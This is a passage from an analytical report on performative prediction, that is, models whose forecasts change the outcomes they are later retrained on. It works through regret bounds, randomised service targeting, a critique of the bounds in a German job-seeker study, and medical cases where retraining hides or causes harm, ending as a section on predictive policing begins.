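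The second stage minimises performative risk, so a video platform that learned its line this way would then publish 0 or 1. An operator that runs experiments to learn how people respond also learns how to make them predictable.

The first stage ignores how badly the random models perform while they are in use. Jagadeesan and colleagues count that cost as regret, which adds up over T deployments the difference between each model's performative risk and the lowest possible one:

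Reg(T) = sum over t of [PR(θₜ) − lowest PR].

A platform that has settled at 0.5 adds 0.15 to its regret at every deployment. Methods that only find stable models therefore cannot, in general, reduce average regret to zero.

Trying options with unknown payoffs while limiting the loss is called a bandit problem, after the slot machine. A gambler learns only what the chosen machine pays, but a trainer who deploys one model can also score every other model on the resulting data. If the trainer knows how sharply the data can change from one model to the next, they can use those scores to bound the performative risk of undeployed models.

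Suppose the job centre knows that its slope is no steeper than 0.6 in either direction. It publishes 0.8 and finds that exactly 32 per cent stay unemployed. On those data a forecast of 1 would have a squared error of 0.68. Publishing 1 could move the frequency by at most 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so the performative risk of 1 is at least 0.56. By the same reasoning, a forecast of 0.62 has a risk of at most 0.42, so the centre can discard 1 without trying it. It can also discard every other forecast above about 0.78. A gambler who knew only the score of 0.448 at 0.8, and how fast scores can change, could not discard any forecast.

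Jagadeesan and colleagues' algorithm repeats this step, deploying models where it is still uncertain and discarding those that cannot be best. Its regret grows at most in proportion to

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) × (cε)^(d/(d+2)),

apart from slowly growing factors. Here ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map, c limits how steeply the loss can change with the data, and d is now a measure of how many nearly optimal models the trainer has to tell apart, at most the number of parameters. Without influence, ε is zero and only √T remains. With influence, halving the average regret can take 2^(d+2) times as many deployments, which is 8 times for d = 1 and 4,096 times for d = 10. If the trainer can assume the proportional shift of the two-stage method, the figure falls to 4.

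The algorithm does not need a convex loss, but the trainer must supply ε in advance. If the job centre wrongly assumed its slope was no steeper than 0.01, it would discard its best forecast, 0.5, after the single trial at 0.8.

### Steering and probing at once

Control engineers met the same problem decades earlier. Feldbaum's *Dual control theory. I* (1960) began a series of papers on controlling a system whose characteristics are initially unknown. The controller has to steer the system as well as current knowledge allows, but also probe it, which means disturbing it to control it better later. A driver in an unfamiliar car does both when testing the brakes on the way to work. *Dual control theory. II* (1960) derives the best strategy in general form, first for an open-loop system, which runs without feedback from its results, and then for a closed-loop system, which has that feedback.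 *Dual control theory. IV* (1961) extends the algorithm to systems with memory and several inputs and outputs.

The value of a probe depends on how long the controller can use what it learns. Suppose the video platform thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its response is 0.1 + 0.8p and an 80 per cent chance that it is 0.3 + 0.4p. Publishing 0.5 gives a squared error of 0.25 in both cases. Publishing 0 gives 0.10 in the first case and 0.30 in the second, for an average of 0.26, so a platform with one round left should publish 0.5.

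With two rounds left, the platform should publish 0 first. Out of 100 visitors, about 10 or about 30 will then watch, depending on which line is true, so the platform can almost always tell which one it is. In the last round it publishes 0 again if the response is steep and 0.5 if it is not, for an average error of 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.22. The total average error over the two rounds is 0.26 + 0.22 = 0.48, compared with 0.50 for publishing 0.5 twice. A first forecast closer to 0.5 would fail as a test. After a forecast of 0.4, for example, the two lines predict 42 and 46 viewers, and chance could easily hide a difference that small.

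This calculation, called dynamic programming, works backwards from the last round. In principle it finds the best mixture of steering and probing for any such problem, but the number of possible histories grows so fast that engineers use approximate methods, such as adding a small probing signal to an ordinary controller.

### Treating people in need while learning what works

The job centre's slope of −0.6 is also the effect of training on a client's chance of staying unemployed. When predictions affect outcomes only through who gets a service, an agency can learn how outcomes respond to its predictions by measuring the service's effect. But if it gives the service only to the people with the highest predicted need, it has no similar untreated people to compare them with. A randomised trial provides this comparison by assigning the service regardless of need.

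Wilder and Welle (2024), in *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need*, look for the best compromise. The agency gives each person with features x a probability π(x) of receiving the service and draws lots accordingly. A score u(x) between 0 and 1 measures need, and is usually the predicted risk of a bad outcome without help. The agency then solves this problem:

- Minimise the average of 1/π(x) + 1/(1 − π(x)).
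- Keep the average of π(x)u(x) at or above a chosen level of targeting.
- Keep the average of π(x) within the budget.
- Keep every π(x) slightly above 0 and slightly below 1.

The variance of the estimated average effect contains the spread of outcomes with treatment divided by π(x), and the spread without it divided by 1 − π(x). The agency knows neither spread before the trial, so Wilder and Welle set both to the same worst-case upper limit. The quantity to minimise is then 1/π(x) + 1/(1 − π(x)). It is 4 at a probability of 0.5, 11.1 at 0.9 and 101 at 0.99, so a little more randomness greatly improves the estimate when assignment is nearly certain.

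Suppose a job centre has 50 training places for 100 clients. Without training, half the clients have a 0.8 risk of staying unemployed and half have a 0.2 risk, so 50 would stay unemployed. Strict targeting, which gives every place to a high-risk client, reaches 40 of those 50, and a plain lottery reaches 25. A weighted lottery that trains high-risk clients with probability 0.9 and low-risk clients with probability 0.1 reaches 37, or 92.5 per cent of the maximum. If the benefit of training varies little between clients, the weighted lottery needs about 2.8 times as many clients as the plain lottery to measure the average effect equally well.

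Wilder and Welle worked with the human services department of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses predictive models to decide whom to help first. One dataset covered 9,213 people who had been eligible for housing assistance, and the bad outcome was frequent emergency department visits. The other covered 76,052 people released from jail, 39 per cent of whom returned within a year. With places for 15, 30 or 45 per cent of people, the optimised lotteries needed about 1.5 to 3 times the sample of a randomised trial to achieve 90 per cent of the best possible targeting. Strict targeting followed by a comparison of people around the cut-off needed 4 to 10 times the sample, and would measure the effect only on people near the cut-off.

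The county did not run these lotteries. Wilder and Welle simulated the services' effects, assuming in the main analysis that the services reduced each person's risk of a bad outcome by 10 per cent. The sample sizes therefore indicate how many people an evaluation would need, but not whether any of the services works. The agency would also learn less from the optimised lotteries about people with very high or very low need than about those near the cut-off, though it can redesign the lottery to learn about a particular group.

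### Harm to participants and deployments that cannot be undone

Even in the favourable example, 5 of the 50 high-risk clients go without training although the centre had a place for each of them. Wilder and Welle accept that officials may have good reason to refuse to withhold places in this way. They argue for allowing some of it because an agency that never measures effects may keep funding a service that helps nobody instead of one that would. That argument is strongest when nobody yet knows whether the service works. It weakens as evidence of a benefit accumulates, because turning a client away is then more likely to deprive them of real help and provides less new information.

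Random predictions can themselves do harm. In lending, they would mean random interest rates, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulation keeps lenders from setting rates at random. In a hospital where doctors withdraw treatment from patients with a poor forecast, randomly raising a patient's predicted risk of death could kill the patient. The operator can make the random changes smaller, but changes a quarter of the size require sixteen times as many people for the same precision.

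Some deployments also allow only one try. A forecast of a bank run can cause the run and destroy the bank, so a forecast of calm can no longer be tested there. Regret does not capture this danger well. Jagadeesan and colleagues cap the loss from any one deployment at 1, so a single disaster barely affects the average if enough good rounds follow. Measuring regret this way assumes that those rounds will happen.

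Their method and that of Miller and colleagues also assume that the data depend only on the model currently in use, so the trainer can withdraw one model and test the next under unchanged conditions. Suppose that half of a forecast's effect arrives a month late, and the job centre's frequency is 0.8 − 0.3 × (this month's forecast) − 0.3 × (last month's). After a long period at 0.5, the centre publishes 0.7 for one month and observes 0.44. It would estimate a slope of −0.3, half the long-run value. Keeping the forecast at 0.7 for another month would correct the error, but if people never return to their old habits, the centre cannot repeat the comparison.

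A small trial avoids most of these risks when one person's prediction doesn't affect anyone else. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that when people do affect one another, changing one person's prediction has a different effect from deploying a new model to everyone. For example, if a routing app sends one driver in a hundred down a country road, those drivers will find the road clear. The app's operator can learn whether more drivers would jam the road only by sending enough of them to cause a jam.

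## Is the loss of learning proved or only bounded?

The job centre's experiment with two forecasts showed that influence does not always destroy knowledge of the original population, and Rodemann and colleagues' theorems do not prove that it must. Each theorem gives an upper bound that the error is very unlikely to exceed, and this bound can rise while the error stays the same.

Suppose training helps 20 of every 100 clients find jobs that 20 others would otherwise have got. Outcomes change for 40 clients, so the response rate is 40 per cent and the response term in the bound is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. But the unemployment rate among clients is still 80 per cent, so a forecast refitted to the new records is still 0.8 and its excess risk is zero.

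### What a lower bound would have to show

A lower bound is a value that the error cannot fall below. To establish the trade-off, this value would have to grow with the response rate and stay above zero however many cases the trainer collects. Such a bound could hold only for the worst response, because responses can cancel out, as in the example. It would also need explicit assumptions about what the trainer knows and which methods the trainer may use.

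The job centre example gives a lower bound for a trainer who refits to the latest records. The model's excess risk on untrained clients is the square of the response rate, however many records the trainer collects, so influence can do lasting harm under this kind of retraining. When few people respond, the harm is much smaller than the upper bound. At a response rate of 1 per cent, the excess risk is 0.0001, while the response term is 0.02 at order 1 and 0.2 at order 2. Other smooth losses behave similarly because they are almost flat near their minimum. A small shift away from the best model raises the risk roughly in proportion to the square of the shift, unless the best model lies at the edge of the permitted range.

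No lower bound of this kind can hold if the trainer may use any method and still has the original sample. The trainer can then fit the first model to that sample, and the bound for that model on the original population has no response term.

The loss is unavoidable if the trainer's only records are changed ones and it doesn't know the response. Suppose the job centre has lost its old files and has only the records from publishing 0.8, which are consistent with a figure of either 80 or 32 per cent for untrained clients. Any forecast the centre makes for untrained clients will be at least 24 points off in one of these two cases, with an excess risk of at least 0.058. More records from publishing 0.8 would not help.

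Rodemann and colleagues argue informally that the trade-off holds more widely than their theorem. They write that changing more people in a random sample in an unknown way cannot guarantee better generalisation. This is correct, but it does not prove that generalisation gets worse. The argument also requires the change to be unknown, since a trainer who knows how the sample changed can reverse the change.

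### The cost of not knowing the response

Kirev and colleagues prove a lower bound for a trainer who has only records from before the release and is unsure how people will respond. Their traffic example can illustrate the proof. Suppose that all roads are alike and that, without the app, each would be congested half the time. A "clear" label halves the chance that a road stays clear, so it is wrong 75 per cent of the time after release. A "busy" label multiplies the chance of congestion by a, and the company knows only that a lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The "busy" label is wrong 80 per cent of the time if a is 0.4, which makes "clear" the better choice, but only 70 per cent of the time if a is 0.6, which makes "busy" better.

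The old records look the same in both cases, so the company is equally likely to choose "busy" in both. In at least one case, it therefore has at least a 50% chance of choosing the wrong label, which adds 5 percentage points to its error. Proposition 4.1 generalises this. Suppose the trainer knows that each parameter of the response lies within some interval, and let w be the total width of these intervals. In the worst case, the excess error is at least w/4 with a probability of at least one half, however many old records the trainer has. Kirev and colleagues cite this result when they say that learning is impossible if the response can be arbitrary.

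The width w measures the company's ignorance of the response, not the response's strength. If a is exactly 0.1 and the company knows it, the response is much stronger than in the example, but w is zero and so is the bound. Strength matters indirectly, because a stronger response allows a wider interval. Suppose that "clear" labels have no effect, and that the company knows only that a "busy" label removes between zero and a share s of the congestion. The interval then has width s, and by the same reasoning the company cannot avoid a worst-case loss of at least s/4.

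Here an upper bound matches the lower bound up to a factor of four. If the trainer assumes the midpoint of each interval, Kirev and colleagues' general bound limits the excess error from ignorance to w. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) similarly shows that a trainer who picks the best model under a mistaken assumption about the response loses at most twice the assumption's largest error. That error is measured by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the company assumes that a is 0.5 when it is 0.4, it misjudges the chance of congestion on a "busy" road by 5 points. The bound then limits its loss to 10 points, although in this example the loss is at most 5.

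Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a cautious alternative that optimises for the worst of a set of possible responses. The road company would then choose "clear", because that label is never wrong more than 75 per cent of the time. It would still lose 5 points if *a* turned out to be 0.6.

### A lower bound that rises with influence

A different task has a lower bound that does rise with the strength of the influence. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study predictors that give a set of possible outcomes instead of a single forecast. The set should contain the true outcome with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent, in the world that a stable predictor produces.

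Let ε again be the sensitivity of the distribution map, now measured by total variation. If ε is below 1, then in the worst case the sets miss the true outcome too often by an amount of order

1/((1 − ε)√n),

apart from slowly growing factors. The trainer therefore needs about 1/(1 − ε)² times as many cases as without influence, which is 4 times for ε = 0.5 and 100 times for ε = 0.9. If ε is 1 or more, no method with a limited sample can guarantee the chosen probability for every such response, unless it is allowed to list every possible outcome.

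The straight-line response shows where the factor 1 − ε comes from. The stable forecast is a/(1 − b). If b is known, an error of one percentage point in a shifts the stable forecast by 5 points for the video platform, where b is 0.8. For the job centre, where b is −0.6, the same error shifts it by about 0.6 points, which is less than without any influence, so a self-negating response makes the stable forecast easier to estimate. The lower bound describes the worst response of a given strength, which in this example is self-fulfilling.

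The impossibility proof uses two worlds that are almost identical. In one, the event's frequency is slightly above whatever forecast the trainer publishes, and in the other it is slightly below, except near the ends of the range. If the gap between forecast and frequency is 0.1 percentage points, the only stable forecast is 0.999 in one world and 0.001 in the other. Publishing 0.5 gives a frequency of 0.501 or 0.499, and the trainer would need about a million cases to tell the two worlds apart. With a larger sample, an even smaller gap would cause the same problem.

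A forecast of 0.5 is almost exactly right in both worlds, so the result does not contradict Perdomo's proof that forecasts can match outcomes however strong their influence is. The trainer can make accurate forecasts but cannot find out where retraining would eventually settle. The result concerns sets of outcomes in the world after deployment, while Rodemann and colleagues' trade-off concerns excess risk on the original population, so the result does not confirm that trade-off.

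### The German job-seeker study

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate their bounds with a 2 per cent sample of German labour-market records from 1975 to 2017. In the first study, the records of 1,816 of 60,147 newly unemployed people had changed after 14 days. The model predicts whether someone will remain unemployed. It is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. The researchers condensed 28 features into four and refitted the model to the changed records.

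The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, measured in nats. A confident and correct forecast has a loss near zero, and a forecast of one half always has a loss of 0.69. According to the paper, the refitted model's loss on the original population exceeds its loss on the changed sample by at most 0.307 nats, with 95 per cent confidence. Sampling accounts for 0.0175 of that bound and the response for 0.2896.

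The paper's own formula does not give this result. The recalculations below are this report's own and use the constants from the appendix of the paper's latest version. In Corollary 3.8, which the study applies, the response term is the product of c, D, the square root of the response rate and a factor for repeated rounds. Both c and D are √5, and the square root of the response rate is 0.174, so the product of these three is 5 × 0.174 = 0.87. The stated value is exactly a third of that. The factor for repeated rounds, printed as 1.097, raises the response term to 0.953 and the total to 0.97.

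| Version of the formula | Sampling term | Response term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result stated in the paper | 0.018 | 0.290 | 0.307 |
| Formula in the appendix's calculation, which omits c from the response term | 0.018 | 0.424 | 0.44 |
| Corollary 3.8 in the main text | 0.018 | 0.953 | 0.97 |
| Corollary 3.8 in the appendix, with ν = 4 | 0.198 | 0.953 | 1.15 |
| The same, with ν = 5 | 0.321 | 0.953 | 1.27 |

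The sampling term differs because the main text raises it to the power 1/p, with p = 2, while the appendix's version of the corollary uses the power 1/ν, where ν is the number of values that describe one case. The proof supports 1/ν. The calculation sets ν to 4, but each case has five values (four features and the outcome), and the study counts all five when it calculates D.

A bound of 0.97 is of no use to a job centre, because the centre could guarantee a loss of 0.69 without any data by giving every client a probability of one half. The bound also has to be added to the model's loss on the sample, so even the stated 0.307 would improve on 0.69 only if the loss on the sample were below 0.39. The models in these studies were weak. Given one person who stayed unemployed and one who did not, they gave the first a higher risk only 60 to 65 per cent of the time.

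Several inputs are also assumptions. The study sets the sensitivity ε equal to the response rate, although the two measure different things. It sets two constants in the sampling term to 1. Its value for c limits how fast the loss changes with the model's parameters, but the proof requires a limit on how fast the loss changes with the data. For parameters as large as 1,000, which the study allows, this second limit could be in the thousands.

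### The simulated training programme

A second study simulates the response of 41,585 people who lost their jobs in 2012. The simulated agency sends the people with the highest predicted risk to training, varying the share from 1 to 50 per cent. The researchers assume that training always works, so they change trainees' outcomes from unemployed to employed. They then apply the same policy to the whole population and plot the bound from Theorem 3.13 for each share. They conclude that the model's predictions become less reliable as more people receive training.

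By the present author's arithmetic, again with the appendix's constants, the bound cannot support that conclusion. This study uses all 28 features, each scaled from 0 to 1, and takes both c and D to be √28. If ξ is the share treated, the response term is

2 × √28 × √28 × √ξ = 56√ξ,

which is 5.6 at 1 per cent and 39.6 at 50 per cent. The study also limits the size of the model's parameters, so that the weighted sum always lies between −5.29 and 5.29. The largest possible loss is therefore ln(1 + e^5.29), or about 5.30. Even at the smallest share, the response term alone is larger than any loss the model could have on any person. The plotted curve rises because √ξ rises, and it would do so whatever happened to the model's actual error.

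The appendix gives two forms of the bound. In one of them, the total falls from 23.8 to 21.0 as the share treated grows from 1 to 3 per cent, because another term shrinks as the response grows. A direct test would have measured the refitted model's error on both the sample and the population at each share.

Rodemann and colleagues describe the exercise as an illustration rather than an application. They accept that their bounds are loose and attribute this to the bounds' generality, but stress that the trainer can check the demanding assumptions about the loss and the model. They suggest that future work could relax those assumptions by making stronger ones about the response.

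This is a fair defence of the theorems, which show what the error could depend on when the trainer knows very little. However, a rising bound is still not evidence of rising error. An agency also cannot use a bound that exceeds the largest possible loss to choose between training 5 per cent and 20 per cent of its clients.

### When a sample and its population respond in opposite ways

The bound in Theorem 3.13 is loose partly because it covers cases where predictions are self-fulfilling in the sample but self-negating in the population. This cannot happen in the simulation, because training moves people from unemployment into work in both.

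A large random sample makes opposite responses very unlikely if each person's response depends only on that person's features and prediction. Suppose a job centre draws 10,000 clients at random from a population in which 80 per cent stay unemployed. The share in the sample will almost always be within 0.8 percentage points of 80 per cent. With ε = 0.6 and the same forecast for both groups, the condition on the response keeps their frequencies within about 0.5 points of each other afterwards, apart from similarly small chance variation in who responds. Their squared errors differ by about 0.01 at most. In the earlier worst case, where the forecast could move up to 10 clients in 100 in either direction, the errors differed by 0.12.

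Random selection gives no such protection when outcomes depend on how many other people receive the prediction. A country road may stay fast when an app recommends it to a few randomly chosen trial users, but jam when the app recommends it to every driver. The prediction is then self-fulfilling in the trial but self-negating in the population, even though both groups trust the app equally. Similarly, job training may put a few clients ahead of other applicants, but if the number of vacancies is fixed, training everyone removes that advantage.

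In such cases the trial and the release follow different response rules, so the condition that keeps a random sample close to its population no longer holds. Rodemann and colleagues' worst case is therefore most realistic for shared roads and scarce jobs. It is much less likely for a medical risk score, because one patient's treatment seldom affects another's recovery unless they compete for the same beds or staff.

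### Which results still conflict

Most of the apparent contradictions disappear once it is clear what each trainer is trying to learn.

| What the trainer wants to learn | Proven loss | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| How people behave without predictions | Refitting to changed records can leave an error that more data do not reduce | The original records, or knowledge of the response |
| How people behave once the model is in use | With old records alone, the worst-case error is at least a quarter of the uncertainty about the response | Observing people who receive predictions |
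| How behaviour depends on the prediction | A single repeated forecast cannot reveal the slope | Varying the forecasts |

Perdomo's forecaster can succeed where Kirev and colleagues' trainer must fail because the forecaster observes people who have received forecasts and the trainer does not. Strong influence also doesn't necessarily prevent learning. Miller and colleagues give conditions under which the performative risk stays convex, so that every local minimum is global, even when the influence is arbitrarily strong. The regret bound of Jagadeesan and colleagues grows with the sensitivity of the distribution map, but it is another upper bound, so it doesn't prove that regret itself must grow.

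Rodemann and colleagues' most general statement of their conclusion, that the more a model affects data, "the less is to be learned from it", does conflict with the work on experiments. A model that affects data more can reveal more about the rule of response. For example, a job centre estimates the slope of that rule more precisely when it varies its forecasts more widely. The statement is defensible only for a trainer who wants to know about the original population and cannot undo the model's changes.

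Trainers can also disagree about what counts as success after deployment. Miller and colleagues show that a stable classifier, one that retraining would leave unchanged, can have the highest possible performative risk, even when the influence is weak and the loss is well behaved. A trainer who wants stability and one who wants the smallest error may therefore choose opposite models from the same data, and more data would not settle their disagreement.

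The advice on which model to release also conflicts, even though all of it concerns the world after release. Rodemann and colleagues recommend the first fitted model because it has the tightest guarantee, while the work on stable predictors favours a model adjusted to people's reactions, such as the job centre's forecast of 0.5. If the centre can observe how the public responds, those observations are better evidence than a loose guarantee. If it has only a trial group that may respond differently from the public, adjusting to that group could make the forecast worse, so the case for the first model is stronger.

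## What happens to models retrained on data they have changed

The views also lead to different expectations about a model's measured accuracy once people use it. If influence makes learning harder, a model retrained on data it has changed should become less accurate. If influence doesn't prevent accurate prediction, the model's accuracy should hold, and if a predictor can steer its environment, accuracy may even rise. The most detailed evidence comes from medicine, where doctors use risk scores to change outcomes, but most of it is theoretical or simulated.

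### How successful treatment hides a risk factor

In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) describe how doctors who act on a model's forecasts of patients' outcomes change those outcomes through treatment, which weakens the link between the outcomes and the model's inputs. They argue that the better the model and the treatment work, the faster the model will appear to degrade, and that refitting it may not be the best response.

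Suppose a hospital admits 200 patients in each round, and 100 of them have a heart condition. Without treatment, 40 of those 100 die, compared with 10 of the other 100. A model forecasts each patient's risk of death, and the hospital treats everyone whose forecast risk is above 20 per cent. Treatment prevents three quarters of the deaths among patients with the condition. After each round, the hospital refits the model using only that round's records.

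| Round | Forecast with the condition | Treated? | Deaths per 100 with the condition | Deaths per 100 without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | None | No | 40 | 10 |
| First model | 40% | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| Retrained model | 10% | No | 40 | 10 |
| Retrained again | 40% | Yes | 10 | 10 |

While the first model is in use, the same number of patients die in both groups, so the condition looks harmless in the records. The retrained model therefore predicts a 10 per cent risk for everyone. The hospital stops treating the condition, and 30 more patients die than in the round before. Their deaths make the condition look dangerous again, and the cycle repeats.

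Whether the first model's accuracy fell depends on how the hospital measures it. Medical researchers often use the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who dies than to a randomly chosen one who survives, with ties counting as half. The first model's AUC was 0.70 on the old records and is 0.50 in use, which is no better than chance. Its calibration is also worse, because its forecast for patients with the condition is now 30 percentage points too high. But its average squared error falls from 0.165 to 0.135, because fewer deaths leave less randomness in the outcomes. The retrained model's average squared error is 0.09 on the records used to fit it and 0.21 once the hospital relies on it.

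The example supports the view that influence makes learning harder, at least for a trainer who wants to know how dangerous the condition is without treatment. It also fits Rodemann and colleagues' advice to keep the first model, whose forecasts no longer match the outcomes but still identify the patients who need treatment.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example about a drug that makes emergency hospital admission more likely. Doctors see the danger in a risk score and take patients off the drug. If analysts then fit a new score to prescriptions from before the doctors acted and admissions from afterwards, it underestimates the drug's danger. Similarly, a successful influenza vaccination campaign can make influenza look like a small risk, and a naive analyst might conclude that people no longer need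 the vaccine.

### Replacing one score with another

Liley and colleagues use the term "naive updating" for replacing each score with one fitted to the latest data while ignoring the old score's effect on those data. They assume that a higher score leads to more treatment and that treatment lowers risk, with both effects changing gradually. Under these assumptions, exactly one score for each kind of patient correctly predicts the risk that remains after doctors have acted on it. Successive scores fall alternately above and below this fixed point. They can settle there if doctors respond weakly enough, but if the slope of the response at the fixed point is −1 or steeper, they eventually alternate between two values. The job centre's forecasts failed to converge at the same threshold.

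Even when the scores settle, the result may be bad for patients. Suppose the hospital drops its cut-off and treats a share of patients with the heart condition equal to their forecast risk p. Their death rate is then 0.4 − 0.3p, and retraining leads to a forecast of about 0.31. The forecast is correct, but about 31 in every 100 of these patients die, whereas treating all of them would reduce the number to 10. Liley and colleagues prove more generally that naive updating is not guaranteed to minimise bad outcomes for a given treatment budget. This is consistent with the proofs that predictions can be accurate even when they influence outcomes, because those proofs address whether forecasts match outcomes, not whether the outcomes are good.

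Liley and colleagues construct a case in which each new model is fitted with a better method than the last, yet measured performance does not improve because the earlier models have changed the data. A hospital that compares only the performance figures could reject the better method.

They also study an alternative in which doctors keep acting on the old score and use the new one in addition. In the heart-condition example, the hospital would keep treating patients flagged by the first model. The second model's forecast of 10 per cent would then be correct, because it describes patients who have already had that treatment. Under simplified conditions, repeating the process brings everyone to nearly the same level of risk, though reaching it could cost far more than the hospital can afford. For some plausible responses, the scores instead vary chaotically. This part of the work was not peer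 reviewed.

Vaid and colleagues (2023) used real patient records to estimate how large such effects could be. According to Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, they analysed 130,000 intensive care admissions from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They simulated what would happen if doctors acted on models that predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days after admission.

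In the first simulation, a hospital used a model that predicted death and then retrained it once. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that the model lost 9 to 39 per cent of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged. According to HealthDay, the researchers held its sensitivity, the share of deaths it correctly predicts, at 90 per cent. For example, if 100 of 1,000 patients died, a model with 80 per cent specificity would flag 180 of the 900 survivors. If it lost a quarter of that specificity, it would flag 360 survivors and still predict 90 of the deaths.

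In the second simulation, which involved no retraining, a hospital used a model to predict kidney injury and later built a new one to predict death. Because kidney injury can lead to death, doctors who prevented the injury also prevented some deaths, and the records came to include severely ill patients who had survived. As a result, the new model's specificity was 8 to 15 per cent lower. The third simulation introduced both models at once, and each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 per cent.

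These results extend the argument to data changed by other models. A hospital could keep a clean record of one model's predictions and still train that model on data altered by another. The simulations support the view that influence makes learning harder, but their results depend on assumptions about how doctors and treatments behave. The ranges show how much damage retraining might do under those assumptions, but a hospital can't use them to determine how much its own models have worsened.

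### Harmful models that stay accurate

A model can also become more accurate because its use harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, because the treatment has side effects. A model predicts who will survive for six months from how fast the tumour is growing, and the hospital decides to treat only the patients with good forecasts, whose tumours are growing slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most.

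Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and that all of them used to get radiotherapy. Seventy of the first group and 50 of the second survived for six months. Without radiotherapy, 70 of the first group would still survive, but only 20 of the second. The new rule withholds radiotherapy from the second group, so 30 more patients die within six months. The model's AUC, the chance that it gives a survivor a better forecast than someone who dies, rises from 0.60 to 0.75 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. Its squared error stays at 0.23. If the hospital then retrains the model, its survival forecast for patients with fast-growing tumours falls from 50 to 20 per cent, and its squared error falls to 0.185.

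In this example, the hospital's rule for using the forecasts steered the outcomes, though nobody intended it to. Measured accuracy improved, as one would expect on the view that predictors can make themselves accurate. The retrained model is also stable, because it correctly predicts that few of these patients will survive and the hospital therefore keeps leaving them untreated.

van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a change in AUC indicates harm. They assume that the model uses one yes-or-no feature, that the old policy treated either everyone or nobody, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's treatment then changes, so the AUC reveals whether that group's outcomes moved towards or away from the other group's.

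| New rule | Everyone treated before | Nobody treated before |
|---|---|---|
| Treat only patients with a good forecast | Rise means harm, fall means benefit | Rise means benefit, fall means harm |
| Treat only patients with a bad forecast | Rise means benefit, fall means harm | Rise means harm, fall means benefit |

The heart condition example belongs in the bottom right-hand cell, where a falling AUC means that the model is saving lives, and the radiotherapy example belongs in the top left-hand cell, where a rising AUC means harm. A hospital that withdrew any model whose AUC fell would stop using the heart condition model and keep the radiotherapy model.

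van Amsterdam and colleagues also calculated the outcomes for a range of invented patient populations. Harmful models with a stable or rising AUC appeared without extreme treatment effects, and in some settings the AUC rose by more than 0.1. The researchers used no patient data, so they show that such models are possible under ordinary conditions without showing how common they are. The practice behind the example does exist, however. Doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer partly to avoid aggressive treatment of patients with a poor forecast.

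In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would at first reveal the change, because the model forecast that 50 per cent of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20 per cent now do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both on the old records and in use only if it changed nobody's treatment or the changes had no effect on the outcome. A model that improves treatment must therefore lose its calibration. Retraining restores the calibration and so removes this sign of the change, whether the change helped or harmed patients.

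*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10 per cent chance of survival. A model trained on data from 2015 to 2020 gives a patient with severe lung failure and an earlier stem-cell transplant a 9 per cent chance. The hospital therefore withholds ECMO from such patients, and they die. After retraining on data from 2020 to 2025, the model gives similar patients no chance at all. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital cannot tell from its records whether these patients would now benefit, because none of them receives it. It could find out only by giving ECMO to some of them.

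### Models in use in real hospitals

Studies often find that deployed models lose accuracy, but their predictions may not be the cause, because patients, treatments and record-keeping also change over time. The review *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) treats some loss of accuracy from such changes as expected, and separately warns that acting on a model can invalidate its predictions. ACP Internist reported that changes in patients and care during the first wave of COVID-19 altered the pattern of sepsis alerts at several hospitals, one of which temporarily switched its alerts off.

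Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems that a large healthcare organisation used in different areas of medicine, comparing their performance before deployment, in the first six months of use, and afterwards. Nobody retrained the systems or changed their thresholds during the study. None of the four maintained its original performance. Their calibration drifted, often before the AUC changed noticeably. Missing inputs and late data were more strongly associated with the decline than changes in the patient population were.

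These findings are evidence against assuming that a model's accuracy will hold, but they don't settle which view is right. The link with missing and late data suggests that part of the decline came from changes in how staff worked and recorded information. Calibration would also appear to drift if doctors prevented some of the outcomes that the systems predicted. Kopanitsa excluded frequently retrained systems and examined performance rather than effects on patients, so the study cannot distinguish a failing model from one that helped doctors prevent the outcomes it predicted.

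Outside researchers who tested a widely used commercial sepsis model found that it was poor at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that low accuracy after deployment can mean that a model works badly in new hospitals, or that doctors acted on its warnings and prevented the outcome. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest checking how often doctors follow a model's recommendations. If doctors often follow them, a fall in measured accuracy may be a sign of success.

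To measure the loss of learning directly, a hospital would need to fit one model to records that its predictions had influenced and another to comparable records that they had not, then test both models on treated and untreated patients. None of these hospital studies did this with real patients. The German job-seeker study did not measure the loss directly either. It calculated bounds on the error and simulated the effect of training. One practical obstacle is that few prognostic models are used routinely in intensive care, and Balcarcel and colleagues report that evidence that they improve outcomes is scarce.

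### Police patrols and recorded crime

Predictive policing systems use past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Officers then record crimes in the places they visit, and the system learns from those records. Even if patrols don't change how much crime people commit, they affect how much of it the police discover. This is a selective labels problem, like that of a bank that sees repayment only on the loans it grants.

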